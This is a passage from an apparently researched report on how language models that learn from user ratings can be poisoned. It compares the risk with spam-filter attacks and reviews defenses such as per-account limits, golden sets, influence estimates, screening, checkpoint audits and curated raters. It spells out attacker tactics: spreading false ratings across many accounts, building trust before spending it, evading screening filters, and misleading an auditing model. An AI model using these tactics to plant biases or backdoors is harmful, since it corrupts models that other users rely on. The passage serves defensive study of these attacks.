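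The attack costs more if the company trains on only a random one in 100 of the ratings it receives. The attacker then has to submit 10,000 ratings to expect 100 to be used, which takes 5,000 accounts at two ratings each. This safeguard works only if the company applies the two-rating limit when users submit ratings. If it applies the limit after the random selection, an attacker could submit 500 ratings from each of about 50 accounts and still have two ratings used from nearly every account.

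A limit on each account's share of the data protects much less. Suppose an attack requires 100 poisoned examples and no account may supply more than 0.01% of the data. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, each account can contribute only one, so the attacker needs 100 accounts. A single account can contribute all 100 if the dataset has a million examples. Souly and colleagues point out that larger datasets also give attackers more places to insert poisoned examples.

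The details of a decaying weight matter too. If a user's *n*th rating counts for 1/*n*, then 100 ratings count for

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2,

and 20 accounts are enough to reach a total weight of 100. If each rating counts for half as much as the one before, no account can ever reach a total of 2, so the attacker needs more than 50. This assumes that the effects of the ratings simply add up, which is only roughly true of a neural network.

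Some attacks do depend on the share of training examples that are poisoned. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used poisoned training examples to plant a liking for Catholicism in a model. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. A company can't know which kind of attack it will face, so it has reason to limit both the number and the share.

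The closest test of such limits is the research on phones, where capping each participant's data worked very well against attackers who could change only that data. Cursor doesn't mention a per-programmer limit in its account of its five-hour training cycle.

### Comparing the new version with the old

Bursztein also advised operators to measure how much a newly trained filter differs from the previous one. One way is a dark launch, in which the new filter runs on live mail alongside the old one but only the old one's decisions take effect. Operators can also run an A/B test or backtest the new filter on past mail. The comparison is simple because both filters choose from the same few labels. If they disagree on 2,000 out of a million messages, staff can read a sample of the 2,000 to see what changed.

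Two versions of a language model will word their replies differently for almost every prompt, and even a single version often answers the same question in different ways. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which differences matter, or use another model to look for them. A dark launch also shows only the new version's next reply, because the user sees and responds to the old version's reply. With a coding agent, the new version can't safely run its commands on the same customer files as the old version unless the operator copies the project.

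An A/B test avoids those problems, but if it measures users' reactions, it can miss faults that users like or don't notice, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update or a code edit that works but is insecure.

All three comparisons can easily miss a change on a rare subject. If one request in 100,000 concerns the software library an attacker has chosen, a comparison of 10,000 requests has less than a 10% chance of including a request about that library.

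### A golden set

A golden set is a fixed collection of test cases that every new version must pass before release. Bursztein recommended including both known attacks and normal content, chosen to represent what the system handles. Cursor's evaluations, including CursorBench, serve much the same purpose for Composer. This method catches a harmful change only if the change affects results on cases the company has already chosen.

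This assumption failed in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, whose attacks hardly changed the model's scores on a short general-knowledge exam. Even when they put false statements directly into the training data, the score fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. When they planted false financial news through ratings, the score rose by about 2%.

An exam like this measures general ability, which the attacks didn't need to reduce. A company could add questions about likely targets, but it has to choose them before it knows what the attacker wants, and the attacker can pick any product, person or programming task the company left out. Filters had the same problem, since no golden set could include the particular bid that a focused attack was meant to block.

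Open-ended output also makes testing harder. A filter with fixed weights gives the same message the same label every time, so one test per message is enough, but a poisoned language model might give the false answer in only 5% of its replies. Even if the golden set includes the right question, the company would have to ask it about 60 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the false answer at least once, and a person or program would have to check every reply.

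Golden sets should work better for known flaws in code. For example, an ordinary program can search for the insecure certificate setting that Hillel and colleagues used. A company could ask each new checkpoint to write thousands of small programs, scan them for a list of known flaws, and compare the rates with those of the previous version. It could also add every attack it discovers to the list, as Bursztein suggested for filters. The test would miss any flaw that the scanner doesn't recognize.

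### Reject On Negative Impact

The defense that Nelson and colleagues proposed for SpamBayes checks each message before the filter learns from it. They called it Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI:

1. Pick 20 messages at random to train on and 50 others to test on.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more of the 50 test messages the second filter gets wrong.
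4. Repeat this five times with different random messages and take the average.
5. Reject the new message if the average damage is too large.

The training set is kept small so that one bad message has a visible effect. Half of the mail was spam, so the 50 test messages included about 25 legitimate ones. Each dictionary-attack message caused the filter to misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages tried caused more than 4.4 extra errors. Any threshold between those two numbers would catch every dictionary-attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

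RONI could not distinguish focused-attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack is meant to block one future email, which isn't among the 50 test messages, so the test shows little damage. Nelson and colleagues described the whole experiment as preliminary.

The general exam in the study by Hillel and colleagues missed the planted falsehoods for the same reason. In both cases, the attack changed responses to something the test didn't cover and left the test results about the same. RONI also tests one message at a time. That works against a dictionary attack, where a single message contains tens of thousands of words, but one false rating has almost no effect until many others shift the model in the same direction.

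Nelson and colleagues also tried a defense that adjusted the filter's two thresholds to suit its current scores. This stopped dictionary attacks from sending legitimate mail to the spam folder, but the filter labeled almost all spam as unsure. A model that writes text has no such thresholds to adjust.

### Estimating the influence of each rating

SpamBayes can run RONI quickly because its training consists of counting words. For a language model, the same test on 100,000 ratings would require hundreds of thousands of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. For rating *i*, the estimated influence is

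I(*i*) = −∇L_val · H⁻¹∇ℓ(*i*),

where ℓ(*i*) is the loss on that rating and L_val is the total loss on a small set of trusted examples. H describes how steeply the training loss curves around the current weights. Apart from H⁻¹, this is the inner product used earlier to explain how training on one example changes the answer to another. A positive value means that giving the rating more weight would make the model worse on the trusted examples.

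Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this method to a reward model with 8 billion weights. They took 15,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies and reversed some of the labels, either 6.56% of them to favor longer replies or 4.17% to favor flattery. They measured how well the influence scores separated reversed labels from the rest using AUC, a standard measure. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reversed label gets a worse score than a randomly chosen unchanged one, and guessing gives 0.5. The method scored 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for other scoring methods.

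It also found mistakes in the original data. People who checked the 100 labels with the worst scores judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. They judged 38 of the flagged labels correct and the other 15 ties, so a company that deleted every flagged label would also lose many correct ones.

The calculation is affordable. It took 11.1 hours for 100,000 comparisons, nearly all of it spent computing and compressing gradients, and a company could divide that work among many processors. The cost can be even lower if the company already knows what bad behavior it is looking for. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) ranked all 378,341 preference pairs used to train an open model by their contribution to one such behavior. This cost $30 with a method that uses the model's internal activity, $320 with a gradient method and $500 with a language model as judge.

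Influence estimates still have RONI's main weakness, which is that they depend on trusted examples that expose the particular fault. Min and colleagues chose theirs to do this, using concise replies, for example, to find a bias toward length. As few as 50 were enough, but when the trusted examples came from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. A company that suspects manipulation of answers about one product could write 50 comparisons about that product, but these would help much less against an attack on a subject it had not thought of. The researchers also reversed the labels using their own simple rules, and no attacker tried to avoid detection.

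### No direct path from feedback to action

Bursztein warned that people will use any feedback mechanism to attack legitimate users and content. He advised operators never to let reports trigger a penalty automatically. They should first check whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. They also shouldn't assume that whoever benefits from false feedback arranged it.

For a language model, the equivalent of a penalty is a change that makes a reply less likely. Live reinforcement learning applies such changes automatically. Cursor's evaluations come afterward and test the resulting checkpoint, so they don't check whether users' reactions were genuine.

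Meta's method for its character chatbots is closer to Bursztein's advice, because trained annotators ranked the replies. An attacker with many accounts could influence what the annotators saw, but not how they ranked it. A separate reward model may also help, as it did against the dishonest annotators in Rando and Tramèr's experiment.

Checking feedback for fake accounts before training on it causes delay. Jackson and colleagues want feedback on the current version, but if Cursor held back each batch for a week, the feedback would be about a version more than 30 checkpoints old. A company that updates its model every few months could easily spend a week on such checks.

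### Less information and fewer trials

Attackers who can see how a system responds can keep adjusting their methods until something works. Bursztein therefore advised operators to give as little feedback as possible, delay it, and avoid detailed error codes or confidence scores. He also advised them to limit how often anyone can test the system, for example by restricting each account and internet address or by asking frequent users to solve a puzzle. He acknowledged that such limits are a major reason why criminals buy fake accounts and use other people's computers.

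A company can hide a spam filter's scores but not a language model's answers, because users need to see them. An attacker who has submitted false ratings can ask the target question before and after an update and compare the replies. If the update raised the rate of the false answer from 5% to 10%, the attacker would need about 430 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 accounts, that is fewer than ten questions per account for each version, which no reasonable limit on usage would prevent.

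The attacker also has an advantage over the company here because, although both can ask the model as many questions as they like, only the attacker knows which one to ask.

A company can still make it harder for attackers to measure their progress. It could keep secret which ratings it used, change versions without announcing it, or wait longer between collecting feedback and training on it. But secrecy about updates also makes it harder for honest users and outside researchers to work out why a model has changed.

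### Screening training data with another model

A language model can read training examples and remove the suspicious ones before another model learns from them. Draganov and colleagues tested this kind of screening along with ten other defenses applied to the training data. Their attack made models favor a target, such as the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or Stalin, by training them on short, harmless-looking answers to ordinary questions. None of the answers openly mentioned the target.

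No filter in the main tests found more than 6% of the poisoned examples. A language model that looked for suspicious themes flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of them, compared with 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. When the researchers told it the target and exactly how the attack worked, it caught only 1.4% to 5.8%. After this filter removed the examples it caught, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favorite in 56% of answers, compared with 50% when the researchers removed a random tenth of the data instead.

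The filters worked better on another dataset, where every poisoned example contained a made-up word. Both the word-frequency filter and the language model caught all the poisoned examples. The word-frequency filter flagged no clean examples, while the language model flagged 6% of them. A simple filter may therefore be enough to stop cruder attacks.

Having another model rewrite every answer reduced the attack's success in GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24% for Reagan, from 66% to 32% for Catholicism and from 59% to 22% for Stalin, but success rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom. Draganov and colleagues' summary calls the effect of rewriting marginal, which understates the three reductions.

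This was a severe test, because the attack's designers knew what screening they had to evade. They had already used a language model to remove any example that detectably favored the target. They also controlled the text of every answer and, in the main tests, poisoned the entire dataset. Someone who can only click feedback buttons can do neither, so the result matters more to a company that trains on text from outside suppliers or other models. Screening might work better on the odd coin-toss requests used in false-rating attacks, though Hillel and colleagues found that the attack worked with several different wordings.

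### Auditing a checkpoint before release

A company can also examine the trained model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor. It could read the training data, query the model before and after training, and run tests it designed. It then gave the training job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested the auditor on eight attacks from earlier studies and five harmless training jobs, with 20 audits of each.

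| What the auditor could do | Attacks detected with no false alarms | Attacks detected at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Read examples and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The same, with ten audits and a final review | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| All tools, single audit | 6.2% | 56.2% |

The simplest audit cost about $1, while the training it checked cost $120 on average. The version with ten audits and a final review would presumably cost more than ten times as much as the simplest audit. Audits with all the tools also cost more than $1, but Egler and colleagues don't give a figure.

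The 1% false alarm rate is based on only 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools, so it represents a single false alarm. With all the tools, the detection rate falls from 56.2% to 6.2% if the threshold is set to exclude that one audit.

Even if the actual false-alarm rate were 1%, a company that releases a checkpoint every five hours would get a false alarm about every three weeks. If one update in 1,000 were poisoned, only about 5% of the alarms would be real. Staff might soon start to ignore the alarms, although they could investigate each one with a more expensive audit. A newer auditor might do better than Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from 2025.

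Egler and colleagues tried and failed to mislead the auditor by adding distracting material to the training data. They thought a sophisticated attacker might succeed, perhaps by adding examples in which the attacker tells the auditor that the dataset is harmless. Draganov and colleagues had less success with audits of their own attack. When they asked a model directly about its preferences, a second model flagged something odd in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

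Other tools compare two checkpoints without a list of suspected faults. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations miss unexpected changes between versions because they test only what their designers had in mind. They compared two ways to look for such changes. In one, a language model reads replies from both versions and describes how they differ. In the other, a sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI's researchers used to find the "toxic persona", compares the models' internal features. The two performed about equally well, so a company may not need access to a model's internals to make a useful comparison.

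An update can also change a model before the change is visible in its replies. *Diff Mining* (2026) runs the versions from before and after an update on the same text, compares the scores they give each possible next word, and collects the words whose scores changed most. These words can reveal what the model was trained on even when the text is unrelated to that subject. If one company's name kept appearing on the list, staff would know to test the model with questions about that company.

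A live update would be a harder test than most of these experiments. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares models' internal features, found no false differences between two identical copies of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. But successive checkpoints of a model that learns from use are never identical, because honest feedback changes them. The tool would have to pick out a small malicious change among many legitimate ones.

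Searching for an unknown target can be expensive. One defense in *ToxScreen* (2026) checks a model's attitude toward about 24,000 candidate names. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge the answers would have cost too much, so a much smaller model did it. The search takes less computing time if the company can first narrow down where to look. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), an audit of three suspected tasks took 0.21 hours on one modern graphics processor when the original model's answers were already on file, and 2.7 hours when they weren't. Both times would fit into a five-hour cycle, though larger models would need more computing power.

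The table compares how well each safeguard suits a language model that learns from use:

| Safeguard | How well it carries over | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on examples per account | Well | Attackers with many accounts |
| Comparison on the same traffic | Partly | Rare subjects, and faults that users like or overlook |
| Golden set | Well for known flaws, poorly otherwise | Targets nobody thought to include |
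| RONI and influence estimates | Partly | Faults that the trusted examples don't cover |
| No direct path from feedback to action | Well for slow updates, poorly for fast ones | Attacks that also deceive the people or signals used as a check |
| Less information and fewer trials | Poorly | Attackers who simply ask the model |
| Screening by another model | Well for crude poison | Examples written to pass the screen |
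| Audits and checkpoint comparison | Promising, but with many errors | Hidden triggers and small changes |

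## Should language models learn only from trusted or curated feedback?

A company can use feedback from all users to find problems, but let only people it trusts decide which replies to reward. Meta trains its character chatbots in roughly this way. This arrangement seems best for most products, although it slows learning and gives a small group a lot of influence.

The options run from open to closed:

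| Who teaches the model | What an attacker needs | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| All users, counted equally | Enough accounts | Protection from fake accounts |
| All users, weighted by their record | Accounts with a good record | Most feedback from new and occasional users |
| Paying or verified users | Subscriptions, false identities or hijacked accounts | Feedback from everyone else |
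| Hired raters | A job as a rater, or a rater who takes bribes | Speed, and the judgment of ordinary users |
| Staff who choose the examples | Influence over the staff or their sources | Most of the data from use |
| Nobody, because the weights stay fixed | Another method, such as evasion | All deployment learning |

### How a mail provider can decide whom to trust

*Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a system that gives more weight to people whose earlier spam reports proved correct. It groups nearly identical messages into campaigns and gives each user a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.

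A user gains trust by being among the first to report a message that the trusted users together identify as spam:

T_new = T + α(1 − T).

This can happen only once in each period, such as a day. A user loses trust by marking a message as "not spam" after the trusted users have identified it as spam, and this can happen any number of times:

T_new = T − βT.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, five days of good reports raise a new user's trust to 0.41, and one bad report cuts it to 0.04. The system adds up the trust scores of users who reported a campaign, excluding scores below a minimum, and blocks the campaign when the total passes a threshold.

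Zheleva and colleagues tested the system on 30 days of reports from a large email provider. On an average day, users sent 1.5 million spam reports but only 30,000 "not spam" reports, so the bots described earlier had few honest votes to outweigh. The trusted group grew to 34,803 people, less than 1% of the provider's accounts. Of the known spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter, 43.8% were reported by at least one member of the group.

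They were also faster than other users, sending 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the message, compared with 83.5% for everyone else. In 35.6% of campaigns, their average report came at least a day earlier, and in 6% it came later. The researchers had chosen the initial members partly for reporting promptly, which explains some of this advantage.

The 43.8% overstates what a working filter would catch, because a provider is unlikely to block a campaign after a single report. Coverage fell significantly when the system required more than one trusted report. In most of the experiments, the threshold was 0.2% of the number of trusted users, or about 70 fully trusted reports for this group. Zheleva and colleagues also couldn't measure how much legitimate mail the system would block, because they had no set of messages known to be legitimate.

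### How an attacker earns trust and spends it

Suppose that a firm wants to block a rival's newsletter. The provider uses α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, trusts users who score above 0.9, and blocks a campaign when the trust of its reporters adds up to more than 20. The firm opens 23 accounts and reports real spam from each of them every day. If every account earns its daily reward, its trust after *n* days is

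1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which passes 0.9 on day 22. The firm can make the rewards more certain by sending out spam of its own and reporting it first. Zheleva and colleagues foresaw this trick and suggested rewarding a random selection of the early reporters instead.

On day 23, all the accounts report the newsletter. Their combined trust is 23 × 0.90 = 20.7, so the filter blocks it. The accounts lose no trust, because the system penalizes only wrong "not spam" votes. An honest subscriber with a trust of 0.95 who rescues the newsletter from the spam folder drops to 0.095, and then needs 21 days of rewards to become trusted again. The provider's staff can correct the scores, but only after they notice. Zheleva and colleagues thought this kind of attack threatened mailing lists but not personal mail, since an attacker would have to report a nearly identical message.

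In their simulations, stricter settings kept more malicious users out of the trusted group but also excluded more honest ones. Of the 1,000 users, 15% were malicious and sent half of each day's reports. Under strict settings (α = 0.1 and β = 0.9), no malicious users stayed in the trusted group, but it included only 78% of the honest users. Under looser settings (α = 0.5 and β = 0.1), it included all the honest users, but 14% of its members were malicious. In both cases, the malicious users reported spam correctly only 30% of the time. Malicious users who always reported correctly got in even under the strict settings, though they made up less than 20% of the group.

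A patient attacker would probably do better against a language model than against a spam filter. Thousands of people receive the same spam message, so honest reports soon counter false ones, but few people rate answers about an obscure software library. An attacker could rate ordinary answers honestly for three weeks, then give false ratings only on that subject. If the company later discovers this and lowers its trust in the accounts, the false ratings will already have changed the model's weights. Attackers can also skip the three weeks by hijacking honest people's established accounts.

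### Helpers and trolls on BlenderBot 3

Meta studied a similar problem in 2022, when it released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot meant to improve through conversations with the American public. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines how such a system could learn from helpful users and ignore trolls.

In their main test, they trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from offensive ones, using 200 messages labeled by simulated users, about ten per user. Half of the users were helpers who labeled everything correctly. In the standard version, the other half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

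To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts and trained a model on all but one of them. They then compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part they had left out, and repeated this for each part. They could drop single examples where the user and the model disagreed, drop every example from users who disagreed too often, or do both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, where guessing gives 50%:

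| Method | Helpers only | Half trolls who reverse labels | Half trolls who mark disguised offensive text as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop the worst users, then suspicious examples from the rest | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Drop the trolls' false data with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

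A user's record helped a great deal against ordinary trolls when the researchers combined it with checks on individual examples. Dropping users entirely discarded too much good data, because even these trolls labeled a fifth of their messages correctly.

When the trolls submitted only offensive text without obvious bad words and marked it as safe, all the methods that dropped data made things worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labeled examples of such text. Rare subjects are a weak point in language models for the same reason.

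They also tested the idea on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Hired workers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. On a sample of 527 messages, the researchers identified the bad ones more accurately when they considered the same user's other messages than when they scored each message alone. But they did not retrain BlenderBot 3 on the cleaned data, so the test doesn't show whether the chatbot would have learned more from it.

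The approach relies on trolls being repeat offenders, which is true of a prankster who insults a chatbot all afternoon but not of a paid attacker with 50 accounts that show no obvious misbehavior.

### Letting users suggest and annotators decide

By 2026, Meta was giving users' reactions a much smaller role. The main reward for its character chatbots came from trained annotators, while predictors of two user reactions only helped to choose training examples. Nie and colleagues call the method rejection sampling. A model writes several replies to a real user's message, scoring models that include the two predictors rank them, and the best reply becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The reinforcement learning that follows does not use the predictors.

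This limits how far biased or poisoned clicks can move the model in one round. Say the model gives a certain bad reply 1% of the time, and the company samples ten replies to each message. Even if the click predictor always preferred the bad reply and nothing else affected the ranking, that reply would win only when it turned up among the ten, which happens with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

Direct reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because it can keep making the reply more likely as long as the reward goes up. But the ceiling applies only to a single round. If the next version gave the bad reply 9.6% of the time, another round would raise that to 63%. Meta's versions were usually weeks apart, so its staff had time to notice a trend, and the annotators' reward model worked against replies that annotators disliked.

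### What do companies say they train on?

The big chatbot companies have kept feedback fairly open, at least in their terms. Their policies for personal accounts differ in detail, but all make an exception for ratings:

| Company | Ordinary conversations | Conversations that a user rates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
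| Anthropic | May train on them if the user's setting allows it | May train on the whole conversation, and stores it for up to five years |
| Google (Gemini) | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on submitted feedback even after an opt-out |

The OpenAI entry comes from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the Anthropic entry from Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, and the Google entry from Infobae's *Cómo evitar que ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini usen tus conversaciones para entrenar* (2026). Anthropic changed its default in 2025. It had previously trained on conversations only if users opted in, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025).

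Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* reports that Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok also train on personal conversations by default, and that Meta gives users in the United States no way to refuse. Business customers' conversations are mostly absent from the data. OpenAI trains on these only if the organization agrees, and Anthropic trains only on those that are rated or that a customer chooses to share. Anthropic's business customers can turn off the rating buttons for their staff.

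We can learn from these policies what the companies may use, but not whether they use it. None of the policies specifies how much a rating counts or whether a rating from a day-old account counts as much as one from an old account. Anthropic does disclose that it removes the link between a rating and the user's identity before using the rating, and that it doesn't combine ratings with the person's other conversations. This protects privacy but would make a reputation system difficult, because the people who train the model can't check whether 50 ratings came from one account. Anthropic could still calculate a trust score before it removes the link, though it doesn't say that it does.

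OpenAI has moved toward training on data from people it has vetted. In October 2026 it told members of its program for cybersecurity specialists that from November 29 it would train on their sessions in a service called Daybreak Blue, even if they had opted out of training. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that members objected at once and that OpenAI then promised them a separate way to opt out. Their sessions can contain customers' code and unfixed security flaws, so the users a company has most reason to trust may be the least willing to share their data.

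### What a small trusted group costs

Hired raters' judgments go out of date quickly. Meta trained a reward model on comparisons that annotators made up to September 23, 2024. The model predicted their choices correctly 72.5% of the time on the September 23 batch, but only 57.2% on the October 18 batch, where guessing gives 50%. After Meta added the October comparisons to the training data, accuracy on them rose to 72.1%. A company that relies on raters has to keep paying for new ratings. Even then, raters may take weeks to learn of a change that programmers discover within minutes, such as a new version of a software library.

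Raters also disagree about what makes a good reply. In another test by Nie and colleagues, three annotators judged each pair of replies. A trained reward model matched their verdict about 71% of the time when all three agreed, but matched a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time. Training on many people's conflicting opinions still worked, because individual tastes partly cancel out. Tastes that all the raters share remain, and a small group hired in a few countries will share more tastes than the public does.

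A small group is also easier to corrupt. If dishonest annotators have to supply 5% of the comparisons, as in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, a company with 40 equally busy annotators could be vulnerable to two of them. An attacker might find it easier to bribe two people than to run thousands of accounts. Verified users are harder to watch than annotators, and an attacker can steal a verified user's password. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the company may ask users to confirm their age or identity, but an identity check doesn't show that a rating is honest.

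### The case for open feedback

Defenders of open feedback can point out that restricting it is sure to have drawbacks, while nobody has publicly confirmed a case of attackers poisoning a language model through ratings. Gmail kept using its users' reports despite repeated attempts to manipulate its filter. Limiting feedback to a trusted few also leaves fewer honest people to contradict any misleading rating that gets in.

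Open feedback also reveals problems that insiders miss. Ju and colleagues argue that data from the public matches what users want more closely than data from researcher-designed tasks. Meta's chatbots sometimes answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and the reward model trained on annotators' choices was biased toward the English replies. Meta used failures from live conversations to build corrective training data and collected new comparisons to fix the reward model. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

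Fresh conversations can also matter. When Meta ran reinforcement learning on messages users had sent to the latest model, its measure of how deeply people engaged was 10.6% higher than when it used messages sent to older versions. Curation also raises a question of fairness, because hundreds of millions of people use these models, and many would object if a few dozen contractors decided how a chatbot should discuss religion or politics.

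This is a strong case for learning from what the public asks, but a weaker one for using public ratings as the reward. In both of Meta's examples, users supplied the conversations, while annotators or reward models trained on annotators' choices evaluated the replies.

Coding assistants are the most plausible exception. A programmer's decision to keep or delete an edit is better evidence than a thumbs-up, and human raters could not keep pace with Cursor's five-hour cycle. In April 2026, GitHub began training on data from individual Copilot users unless they opted out. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub's chief product officer said that real-world use improves the models, and that internal tests with data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates. Those tests support learning from real programming work, but Microsoft's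 employees are a trusted group, so they are weak evidence about the value of training on everyone's data.

### Learning for one user or organization at a time

A company can also accept feedback from everyone but limit whom it affects. It trains a small add-on, such as a LoRA module, for each user or organization instead of changing the shared weights. A false rating then affects only the user or organization it came from. A million add-ons, each with 20 million weights at two bytes per weight, would take up 40 terabytes, so storage would not be a serious obstacle.

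The main drawback of learning from each user separately is that nobody benefits from what others have taught the model. A person who rates five replies a week supplies 260 ratings a year, which may be enough to teach a preference for short answers but not to fix a rare bug. Email providers also had to choose between individual and shared learning. Zheleva and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that building each person's judgments into the filter may not be worthwhile for a large provider.

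Containing feedback to separate copies of a model limits how many people an attack can harm, but it can make each attack easier because fewer honest users offset the attacker's feedback. An employee with a grudge might be one of only 500 people training a mid-sized company's coding assistant, compared with millions of users for a public chatbot. Containment also doesn't help when users want their own copy to misbehave. Someone who wants help with crimes could reward their copy for complying, with no honest users to correct it. A personal copy could also learn to flatter a user who enjoys flattery, because that user would be the only one rating its replies.

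Lessons could still pass between groups if staff reviewed them first, as in the Snowflake demonstration, where an employee had to approve the rule about test orders. The shared model would then learn only from curated examples, which the personal add-ons would help the company find.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act regulates some systems that keep learning, but it doesn't specify whose feedback they may learn from. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for screening job applicants and scoring credit. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs. For example, a recruitment tool that showed employers only its top ten applicants and then trained on whom they hired would never learn whether the eleventh was better.

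The article also requires measures against data poisoning, where appropriate. A company could probably comply either by taking open feedback with good safeguards or by using hired raters.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments have moved them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot or coding assistant is not high-risk merely because it learns from its users, and the Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Article 15 will therefore not apply to most of the filters and language models discussed here.
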